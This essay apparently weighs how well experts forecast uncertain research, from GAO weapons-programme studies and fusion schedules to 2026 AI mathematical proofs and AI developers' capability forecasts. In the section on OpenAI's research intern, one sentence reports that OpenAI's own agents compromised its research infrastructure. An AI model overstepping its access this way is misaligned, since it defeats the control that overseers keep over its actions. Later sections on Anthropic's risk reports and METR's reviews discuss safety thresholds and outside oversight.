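GAO used technology readiness levels to study the same question in *Best Practices* (1999). Its auditors asked managers at six successful companies and five weapons programmes how mature 23 technologies had been when product development began. Programmes whose key technologies were at levels 6 to 8 met their cost, schedule and performance targets, or were on course to. Military programmes that accepted technologies at level 5 or below had significant overruns. The Army began developing an anti-tank munition when its key technologies were at levels 2 and 3, and the programme exceeded its budget by 88 per cent and its schedule by 62 per cent.

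This evidence is weaker than it sounds because GAO picked companies known for success, and the managers rated the technologies after the fact. The successful projects also included uncertain work. Ford spent ten years on voice controls before putting them in a 1999 Jaguar, and the satellite maker Hughes waited more than ten years for a new solar cell. The companies did the research before they scheduled the product, so a delay in the research could not make the product late, and the product schedules are little guide to how long the research took.

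Companies that worked this way could also drop a technology. The US Navy wanted a new weapon ejection system for its Virginia-class submarines, but used an existing one when the new technology failed to mature. The Comanche helicopter programme could not do this because it was required to use advanced sensors that were not ready, and its costs and schedule grew.

The most often quoted figures come from GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), which covers 62 weapons programmes. Costs rose by 32.3 per cent in programmes that began development with immature technologies, and by 2.6 per cent in those that began with mature ones. Only 16 per cent of the systems had fully mature technologies at the start. The cost increases appear to cover development alone, measured from the first full estimate. Many of the programmes were still under way, so costs were likely to rise further. That may be one reason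 the gap is so much smaller than in Marshall and Meckling's data.

American defence officials have since tried to speed up programmes with a fast track, on which each should produce a working prototype or start fielding equipment within five years. They intended it for technology that was nearly ready, but according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 18 of the 40 programmes that joined between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4. Eight of those 18 are still on the track, and seven of them still have immature technologies. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full production within five years.

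Since 2018, eleven of these programmes have started without identifying the technologies they depended on, and several later found that they needed some that were not ready. The Army took seven years to identify the critical technologies in its XM30 combat vehicle. The programme to replace the B-52 bomber's engines, which also began on the fast track, should now deliver its first usable aircraft 14 years after it started.

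A programme that delivers nothing can also look successful when judged by dates alone. The Navy's air-launched hypersonic missile finished its fast-track effort earlier than planned, but GAO notes that it delivered no capability.

GAO recommends that fast-track programmes start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately. This would very likely make the programmes' dates more reliable, but it would not make the research any faster.

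### Overruns despite mature technology

One analysis of GAO's own data found the opposite. *A Mixed-Method Analysis of Schedule and Cost Growth in Defense Acquisition Programs* (Hans, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2021) followed 19 weapons programmes through GAO's annual reports from 2003 to 2017. Among the 17 with enough data, those that began with a larger share of mature technologies had larger cost overruns. If there were no relationship, a result this strong would appear in only about one in 2,000 samples.

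The result depends on how the study measured cost. It used each programme's total cost, apparently without adjusting for how many units the military bought.

| | LHA 6 assault ship | DD(X) destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| Ships planned at first | 1 | 32 |
| Ships planned at the end | 3 | 3 |
| First total cost | $3.4 billion | $37.8 billion |
| Final total cost | $10.0 billion | $23.6 billion |
| Change in total cost | +190% | −37% |
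| Change in cost per ship | −3% | +568% |

The LHA 6 began with mature technologies, and its cost growth looks severe only because the Navy bought three ships instead of one. The DD(X) had just one mature technology out of twelve in 2006, but its total cost looks low because the Navy cancelled nearly all the ships. The cost of each remaining ship rose almost sevenfold, partly because the per-ship figures include a share of the development cost. Marshall and Meckling corrected for such changes in quantity. Two cases can't show what the correlation would be after that correction, but without it, both weaken the measured link between immature technology and cost growth.

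But the finding is not entirely an artefact. Satellite programmes tended to start with more mature technology than other weapons programmes and still had the largest overruns. AEHF, a military communications satellite programme, had matured all 14 of its critical technologies, yet its total cost rose from $6.3 billion to $12.9 billion while the number of satellites rose only from five to six. The problems arose when engineers combined and tested the parts. Hans and colleagues also classified the reasons that GAO gave for overruns. Immature technology was a leading reason in the first half of the programmes' records, while testing problems caused significant overruns in the second half.

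NASA had tested the James Webb Space Telescope's main inventions, including lightweight mirrors and the material for its sunshield, before fixing the budget in 2008. The telescope was due to launch in 2014 but launched in December 2021, at about twice the budgeted cost. An independent panel that reviewed the project in 2010 blamed budgeting and management, not the technology.

Even when every part has a high readiness level, combining the parts is still uncertain, and an unrealistic budget can cause an overrun. An outsider should therefore treat immature technology as a strong warning but be much less reassured by mature technology, particularly if nobody can test the whole system under real conditions before launch.

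### Projects that failed

Most of this evidence comes from projects that produced something. Meadows and Marquis (1968) also included failures in *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects*. They gathered records of 144 completed projects from five industrial laboratories, three of them in chemical companies. The projects either succeeded commercially, failed technically, produced something nobody bought, or stopped for another reason, such as a staff shortage.

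The cost estimates were poor. Even in the chemical laboratory that forecast total project cost best, the estimates explained only 25 per cent of the variation in actual costs after a best-fit straight-line correction. In another, 38 per cent of projects cost no more than estimated, but a quarter cost more than 2.4 times the estimate. A third laboratory forecast only one year's spending at a time, and its forecasts explained between 57 and 74 per cent of the variation.

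Meadows and Marquis recorded who had suggested each project in one laboratory, but did not measure novelty directly. Projects suggested by customers had an average overrun factor of 1.27, compared with 2.02 for those from the marketing department and 2.20 for those from the laboratory's own scientists. Meadows and Marquis suspected that customers mostly asked for changes to existing products, while scientists proposed harder problems. Customers' ideas were also much more likely to succeed commercially.

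Two of the laboratories had also recorded an estimate of each project's chance of success before approving it, but these estimates were of little use. At one, a chemical laboratory, neither the estimated chance of technical success nor the estimated chance of commercial success usefully separated the projects that succeeded from those that didn't. At the other, part of an equipment manufacturer, an earlier analysis had found that projects with better estimated odds succeeded somewhat more often, but the link was too weak for accurate predictions. The samples were small, with only 20 projects in the commercial comparison, so the comparisons could have missed a modest ability to predict success.

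Failed projects also went further over budget than successful ones in all three laboratories where Meadows and Marquis could compare them. Some may have run over because the problem was too hard, and managers may have stopped others because they were running over. Either way, counting only successful projects makes overruns look smaller than they are. More than half of the laboratories' development money went to projects that never became commercially successful products.

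A bad forecast can make a project take longer. Meadows and Marquis describe a computer simulation of a development project that needed at least 36 months but took 58 when managers underestimated the work by half. In such models, managers who discover the shortfall late have to move people from other projects, and the newcomers need time to learn the work. The 58-month figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible for any team that staffs a research step as if it were routine.

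The RAND studies have no comparable data on failure. All the chemical plants were built, so even the seven research-stage estimates, which averaged half the final cost, were for projects that were eventually completed.

Marshall and Meckling also left out basic research and the first experimental tests of new ideas. They did this only to keep the study manageable, and stressed that the omitted work was no less uncertain. Their average factor of 3.4 to 5.0 for large advances therefore applies to weapons whose main components had already worked in an experiment. The seizure predictor has not reached that stage, and neither has any other project for which nobody has a method.

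## Predictions about when open scientific problems would be solved

Scientists have often predicted how problems with no known method of solution would turn out. These predictions provide some of the evidence that the cost studies lack, though many of the famous ones were not meant as careful forecasts.

### Flight and nuclear energy

In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew on 17 December 1903, a little over two years after the prediction, for an overrun factor of about 0.05. According to American Heritage, their best flight that day lasted 59 seconds, and by October 1905 their third machine could stay up for half an hour.

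Wilbur was a builder and knew as much about the problem as almost anyone alive. When he made the prediction, the 1901 glider had just produced far less lift than expected from the published tables. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel and measured lift themselves, which removed much of the difficulty. The only evidence that he made the prediction is his recollection seven years later.

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about atomic energy in Leicester on 11 September 1933. The next day's *Times*, as quoted by Today in Science History, reported him as saying that anyone expecting "a source of power from transformation of these atoms is talking moonshine". *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a news agency report in the Ashburton Guardian, gives a slightly stronger version, in which experiments proved such hopes to be moonshine. Nine years later, a team led by Enrico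 Fermi ran the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in Chicago.

Rutherford gave no date. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) points out that his speech concerned only reactions set off by a proton beam from a new accelerator, which he rightly considered a hopeless way to produce power. The method that worked used neutrons to split uranium, and nobody discovered that uranium could split until December 1938. An expert can judge every known approach correctly and still be wrong about the prospects for a solution, because it may come from an approach that nobody has thought of.

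Fermi was also doubtful at first. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had conceived the chain reaction, later recalled that in early 1939 Fermi called it a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. The chain reaction's eventual success can't by itself show that ten per cent was too low, though people tell this as a story about an expert who was wrong.

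### Fusion

In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that within two decades someone would find a way to control the release of energy from fusion, the joining of light atoms. No fusion plant was producing power in 1975.

An American government plan of 1976 was more careful and tied its dates for a demonstration power plant to funding. They ranged from 1990 with the largest budget to 2005 with a modest one. The plan gave no date for flat funding, and American spending later fell below even that level. The dates may have been far too early, but we can't tell because nobody funded the work they assumed.

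The National Ignition Facility in California is a cleaner test, since it had both the money and a deadline. It fires lasers at a tiny fuel capsule to achieve ignition, which means getting more energy from fusion than the lasers deliver to the target. Builders finished the lasers in March 2009, more than five years late, and the laboratory planned to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. It succeeded on 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. Measured from the completion of the lasers, the laboratory had allowed three and a half years and needed almost fourteen, an overrun factor of 3.9.

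Computer simulations had predicted that the capsules would ignite, but the real capsules compressed less evenly than the simulated ones. In 2012 the laboratory had a working laser but could not tell whether ignition was one year away or thirty. Even the 2022 shot was far from what a power station would need, since the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid.

ITER, an international fusion reactor under construction in France, has had four main schedules.

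| Year of schedule | Planned start of operation | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 |

After eighteen years, the starting date was no closer. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 2034 date is for a more complete machine than the earlier dates were. The date for running on deuterium and tritium, the fuel that produces substantial power, slipped from 2027 to 2035 and then to 2039.

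Much of ITER's delay came from manufacturing and assembly, including repairs to faulty components. Its main scientific question, how a plasma behaves when fusion provides most of its heat, can't be answered until the machine runs. The delays are therefore very weak evidence of how hard that question is, and their resemblance to the constant-rate model of a research step, in which the expected wait never shrinks, is misleading.

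### Why the famous cases are a biased sample

These cases show that experts can be too optimistic or too pessimistic about when a problem will be solved. They don't show how often experts are wrong, because people remember the embarrassing predictions. A pessimistic prediction becomes famous only if somebody solves the problem, and people rarely record the correct ones, such as dismissals of perpetual-motion machines.

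If a hundred perfectly calibrated scientists each give a ten per cent chance to a different discovery, about ten of the discoveries will happen. Later writers will quote the scientists who doubted those ten as experts who failed to predict them, and will forget the other ninety. Retellings also tend to omit the conditions attached to predictions, as they did with Rutherford's accelerator and the budgets in the 1976 plan.

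### Investigators' forecasts for their own trials

A fairer test is to collect the forecasts in advance and then check all of them. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials and asked how likely it was that the main result would favour the treatment, that the trial would meet its recruitment target, and that it would finish on time. They received 740 replies.

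Recruiting patients for a clinical trial and finishing it on time are execution steps, since hospitals have run thousands of trials. Finding out whether the treatment works is closer to a research step.

Benjamin and colleagues graded the forecasts by Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The last column gives the score a forecaster would get by always answering with the success rate of earlier or similar trials.

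| Event | Trials | Average forecast | Actual rate | Investigators' score | Past-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result favours the treatment | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Finished on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The investigators did worst at predicting whether they would finish on schedule, the most routine of the three predictions. A third of them were at least 90 per cent sure they would finish on time. The investigators would have scored much better by answering 50 per cent every time.

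The investigators were better at predicting results than schedules. If we pick one trial that succeeded and one that failed, the successful one had the higher forecast about 76 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. For finishing on time, the figure was only 55 per cent. This suggests that an outsider would do better to correct the result forecasts for bias but replace the schedule forecasts with the past rate. Subtracting the average bias of 16 points from every result forecast would improve the score from 0.25 to about 0.22, slightly better than using the past rate. Subtracting 59 points from every schedule forecast would improve that score only to about 0.17, still worse than using the past rate. Both corrections use the bias in these same trials, which nobody could have known in advance, and the sample of results is small.

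The evidence that investigators know something about their results in advance also conflicts with Meadows and Marquis, who found that estimated chances of success in industrial laboratories were nearly useless. Trial investigators may predict better because earlier studies have often already tested the treatment.

Only 17 per cent of the investigators replied, nobody paid them to be accurate, and some may have wanted to sound confident. The past rate is also flawed because it came from trials that had already finished, 27 per cent of which were on time. The survey also counted trials that were still running after their planned date, and only 13 per cent of its trials were on time. Survivorship bias probably explains part of that difference.

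### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics has good records of problems that nobody knew how to solve, because mathematicians publish conjectures, which are statements they believe but can't prove, and other people record the date of the proof. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a list of conjectures that the research group AI Impacts took from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The analysis included conjectures that were still open, so it avoided the mistake of averaging only the solved ones.

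The share of problems still unsolved halved about every 117 years, which means an unsolved problem had a constant 0.6 per cent chance of being solved each year. With a mixture of easy and hard problems, that chance should have fallen over time. The growing number of mathematicians may have offset the decline, or the list may be too distorted to tell.

Bergal warns that the list contains only conjectures that people remember. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the solution rate look too high. A conjecture may also be famous because it went unsolved for so long, which would make the rate look too low. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

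Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. At the start of 2026, the two obvious methods gave the same chance of a proof that year. Bergal's rate gave 0.6 per cent, and Sevilla and Erdil's rule, which uses only the time already spent, gave one in 167.

### The proofs of 2026

On 19 November 2026, a dinner guest asked the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls advising the guest not to be sure of such things any more. The next morning, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof by the company's models.

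One surprise with a 0.6 per cent chance could be luck, but there were many more. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. At Bergal's rate, we would expect 0.3 of 100 problems to be solved in six months, and 32 to take about 65 years. The hazard rate over those six months was about 77 per cent a year, roughly 130 times Bergal's.

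The earlier solution times probably described the past accurately enough, but they were a poor forecast because the rate at which problems are solved depends on the available tools as well as the problem. A new tool raised that rate for hundreds of problems at once. Although the record covered several hundred conjectures, all of its data came from before such a tool existed, so it contained no information about how fast problems would be solved with one.

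A forecaster can allow for this in advance. At the old rate, a conjecture has a 6 per cent chance of being solved within ten years. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody invents a tool that raises the rate to 77 per cent. The ten-year chance is then 21 per cent, mostly because of the tool. The 2 per cent is a guess that forecasters can't improve by studying past solution times.

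William Gasarch, a computer scientist, made three forecasts of when the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems, would be proved. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recounts predicting in 2006 that a proof would come by 2011, which was too early. In 2016 Gasarch predicted a proof by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 Gasarch expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years, but OpenAI published one that October.

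Gasarch's forecasts got longer as the years passed without a proof, as they should under the unknown-rate model. But by January 2026 forecasters had evidence besides the time elapsed, since AI systems had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad the previous summer. Few experts gave this evidence enough weight. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens says he had thought of one of OpenAI's October results, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction".

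The new rate is no safer to extrapolate than the old one. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. Of those 372, the model fully solved 63 per cent (about 6 per cent of all the problems tried) and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. The remaining problems are harder on average than the solved ones, so the rate should fall unless the models keep improving.

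### Why other research may not speed up as much

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Leech and colleagues found that 42 per cent of OpenAI's October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant, but that is usually far easier than checking a long proof. Each result took the model about three hours of computing. The model could be wrong many times with little consequence, much like the agents that rewrote Bun with the help of its tests.

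Only 21 per cent of the 372 breakthroughs were counterexamples, an easy kind of result because a single exception is enough to disprove a general claim.

Few other research steps allow such quick checks. In one night, an AI system might suggest a thousand ways to predict seizures, and the wristband team could test them on any recordings it already had. If none of those recordings contained a usable signal, the team would have to build a different sensor, recruit patients and wait for them to have seizures. Most of the trials in Benjamin and colleagues' survey failed to recruit enough patients, and faster mathematics wouldn't have helped them. Research on algorithms, where a program can measure the result, is probably much closer to mathematics.

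Understanding a solution also takes longer than finding it. *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, spent several weeks doing almost nothing but studying OpenAI's proof with other specialists. A mathematical problem counts as solved before anyone has studied the proof in this way, but people may need to understand why a method works before they can rely on it in a medical device or a bridge.

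### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

After this wave of proofs, experts who had seen the same results still disagreed about what would come next. The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. For example, it is easy to check that 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another, but nobody knows a fast way to find such a group. Nearly all specialists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

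In October, Aaronson took some comfort that OpenAI's results did not include a proof of P ≠ NP, "surely not for lack of trying". Seven weeks later, he reported feeling for the first time that a proof "is not far" (Aaronson, 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). In the days before, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the problem that specialists had regarded as a warm-up since the late 1970s. OpenAI had then proved a minimum on the number of steps needed to multiply large matrices (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Aaronson had never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP itself.

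Lance Fortnow, who works in the same field, took the opposite view eight days later in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". A proof would have to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including every possible neural network, and nobody understands computation well enough to do that. He compares using language models on the problem to a large group of cavemen trying to reach the moon, because too many steps are still missing.

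A reader replied that AI may soon do centuries of mathematics in months, so Fortnow's confidence amounts to being sure that humans would fail for centuries. The reader also cited the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, whose proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. That must once have looked just as hopeless, but mathematicians eventually did it with techniques that did not exist when Kepler posed the problem.

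The reader's argument weakens Fortnow's case, because a long list of missing steps is much less of an obstacle if machines can also work through it. But it assumes that AI will keep speeding up on the kind of problem it has so far failed to solve. Aaronson's evidence is more specific, since it concerns neighbouring problems that seemed about as hard. It still depends on a judgement of difficulty, though, and such judgements had proved unreliable that same week. If experts misjudged how hard matrix multiplication was, they may also be wrong about how close it is to P versus NP.

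Neither of them gave a probability. "Not far" has no date, and if Fortnow is right, nobody will be able to confirm it for a long time. Past rates give widely different chances of a solution within ten years. The chance is 6 per cent at Bergal's rate, 15 per cent under Sevilla and Erdil's rule, because the problem dates from 1971, and more than 99.9 per cent at the rate from the second half of 2026. The last figure is surely too high, since AI systems have probably already tried the problem and failed, but the first two assume that mathematicians will keep working with roughly the tools they had before.

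## AI developers' capability forecasts compared with what happened

The companies whose models solved many mathematical problems in 2026 also publish forecasts of what their models will do next and when. They know these models better than any outside mathematician does, and several of the forecast dates have passed.

### Early forecasts and self-driving cars

Everyone in this table was building the technology in question or about to start.

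| Forecast | Due | What happened | Who could judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop proposal, 1955: "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems | Summer 1956 | Too vague to score | Nobody |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 | Anyone |
| Simon, 1965: machines can do "any work a man can do" | 1985 | Not yet | Anyone |
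| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | 2017 with a safety driver, 2020 without | Anyone |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019: "over a million robotaxis" on the road | 2020 | None that year | Anyone |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 2025: AI writes 90 per cent of the code | June to September 2025 | Disputed | Mostly Anthropic |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2025: an "intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | OpenAI says it has one | OpenAI |

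The chess forecast took four times as long as predicted to come true, and Simon's 1965 forecast remains unmet after more than three times the predicted time. The Dartmouth proposal, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence", was more accurate because its forecast of a significant advance was more modest. Newell and Simon came to the workshop with a program that proved theorems in logic, and a generous judge could count that as such an advance.

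*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collects 95 predictions of when AI would match humans. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which is soon enough to interest a funder but so distant that few people will check whether the prediction came true.

Whether Brin's five-year forecast from 2012 was right depends on how literally it is read. It was literally right, because in April 2017 Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, began giving rides to volunteers in Phoenix with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo didn't open rides with nobody behind the wheel to the public until October 2020, eight years after the forecast and 1.6 times as long as Brin predicted.

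An outsider who gave up on the technology in 2020 would also have been wrong. By November 2026, according to Fortune, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week and, by its own analysis, had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But unusual situations were still causing trouble fourteen years after Brin spoke. Waymo had just stopped driverless freeway rides across the country after several cars drove into a construction closure.

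Anyone could see in 1967 that no computer was chess champion. The two newest forecasts are harder for outsiders to check because they depend on figures held mostly by the company that made the forecast.

### Amodei's forecast about code

On 10 March 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 per cent of "the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do.

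Nothing published by that September showed that this had happened across the industry. In April 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said that AI's share was 20 to 30 per cent in some of the company's projects. In October Amodei said the forecast had come true at Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with.

Later statements leave the date unclear even for Anthropic. The company said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Infobae reported in October 2026 that a securities filing put Claude's share of the company's code contributions in September at over 90 per cent. The filing is better evidence than a remark on stage, because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors.

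| Whose code | When it reached 90% | Months after the forecast | Overrun factor, allowing six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and some partners, according to Amodei | By October 2025 | 7 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic, according to its filing | By September 2026 | 18 at most | 3 at most |
| All programmers | Unknown | – | – |

An outsider in March 2025 would naturally have taken "the code" to mean everyone's code. On that reading the forecast failed, and an employer who stopped hiring programmers because of it would have acted too soon. Amodei's defenders can reply that he saw the direction correctly when many programmers thought the idea absurd, and that his own company reached that point within a year and a half. But his forecast was probably too early even for that company, the one he knew best. It took about 1.2 to 3 times as long as he predicted, which is similar to the overruns on ordinary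 software projects.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much AI helps. According to the filing, engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, but this does not mean that Anthropic's research is moving 45 times as fast. Models often write more lines than a person would for the same job, and people ask them for programs they would not have written by hand.

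### OpenAI's research intern

In a livestream in October 2025, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "we think it is plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) also quotes his second target, "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman wrote at the time that OpenAI might "totally fail" at these goals. Because he called the first target "plausible" without giving a probability, missing the date would not have made his statement false.

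On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its first target, an AI research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In March, Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) had described the goal as an "autonomous" intern for tasks of that length. Human interns need direction too, so the change from "autonomous" to "under human direction" may mean little, but it made the target easier to hit.

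Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns how much its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and an eight-hour run counts as a workday even if the agent produces nothing. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

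Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power by then, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

The evidence closest to the definition comes from an AI classifier that checked whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone intervened at least once, and a task of a few days is several times longer. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output.

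Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. OpenAI probably does have something that deserves the name, since models can now do many well-defined tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. But a company that chooses the definition at the deadline is very unlikely to miss its goal, so this success is weak evidence that OpenAI forecasts well.

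OpenAI has also not yet said what test a system would have to pass to meet its March 2028 target, which it describes as a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. The date could also slip for reasons unrelated to the system's ability. In July OpenAI found that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. When it restricted its Astra models again in August, the computing they used for this kind of training fell by a further 59 per cent in a week, but work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing.

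### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

Builders can also misjudge how fast they are already moving. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

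The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses that threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

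The published statement was too low, but the private estimate was nearly right. A company has an obvious reason to stay below a threshold it set for itself, though nothing in METR's account shows that this affected the statement's wording.

An earlier Anthropic report relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models. In May, METR criticized the survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on other evidence, METR still agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

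METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Most of its team concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This figure is very uncertain. The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively judged that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

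Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

Anthropic's own staff gave a far higher number, saying in informal polls on the company's chat system that its best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work on average. METR's trial with open-source developers showed that people are unreliable judges of their own speedup, and METR gave the polls very little weight. In another METR survey (2026), the median technical worker reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

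A twelvefold personal speed-up and a twofold company speed-up could still both be true. Suppose that better methods and extra computing power used to contribute equally to progress. If computing keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers and experiments, and experiments also need computing. If researchers and experiments matter equally, tripling the output takes researchers who work nine times as fast. Cotra gets a range of four to nine from similar reasoning, and raises it to perhaps ten because the easiest ideas are found first. The match with the polls may be a coincidence, since the calculation rests on a very simple model.

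Other researchers had expected much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic's cautious public statement was closer to the truth than the forecasts of these researchers, who study the question professionally.

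### Tournaments, surveys and benchmarks

Outside forecasters made the same kind of mistake in 2022, in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament on long-term risks. One question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The median answer was 2030 among subject experts and 2035 among superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The experts put the chance of a win by 2025 at 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters put it at 2.3 per cent, but an AI won gold in July 2025.

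Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average chance of about 25 per cent, and the superforecasters about 10 per cent. Four surprises are harder to attribute to bad luck than one, but the questions are not really independent, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. The superforecasters' good general record apparently did not protect them from misjudging one technology.

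Epoch AI reviewed a survey from the end of 2024 in which 421 people predicted AI's progress during 2025. Most had worked or studied in AI, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
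| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts were mostly good. Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. For Cybench, some respondents thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores because they would look dangerous. The comparison makes the forecasters look slightly more accurate than they were, because OpenAI announced a model that scored 24 per cent on FrontierMath while the survey was still open, so some of them knew that most of the rise in that score had already happened.

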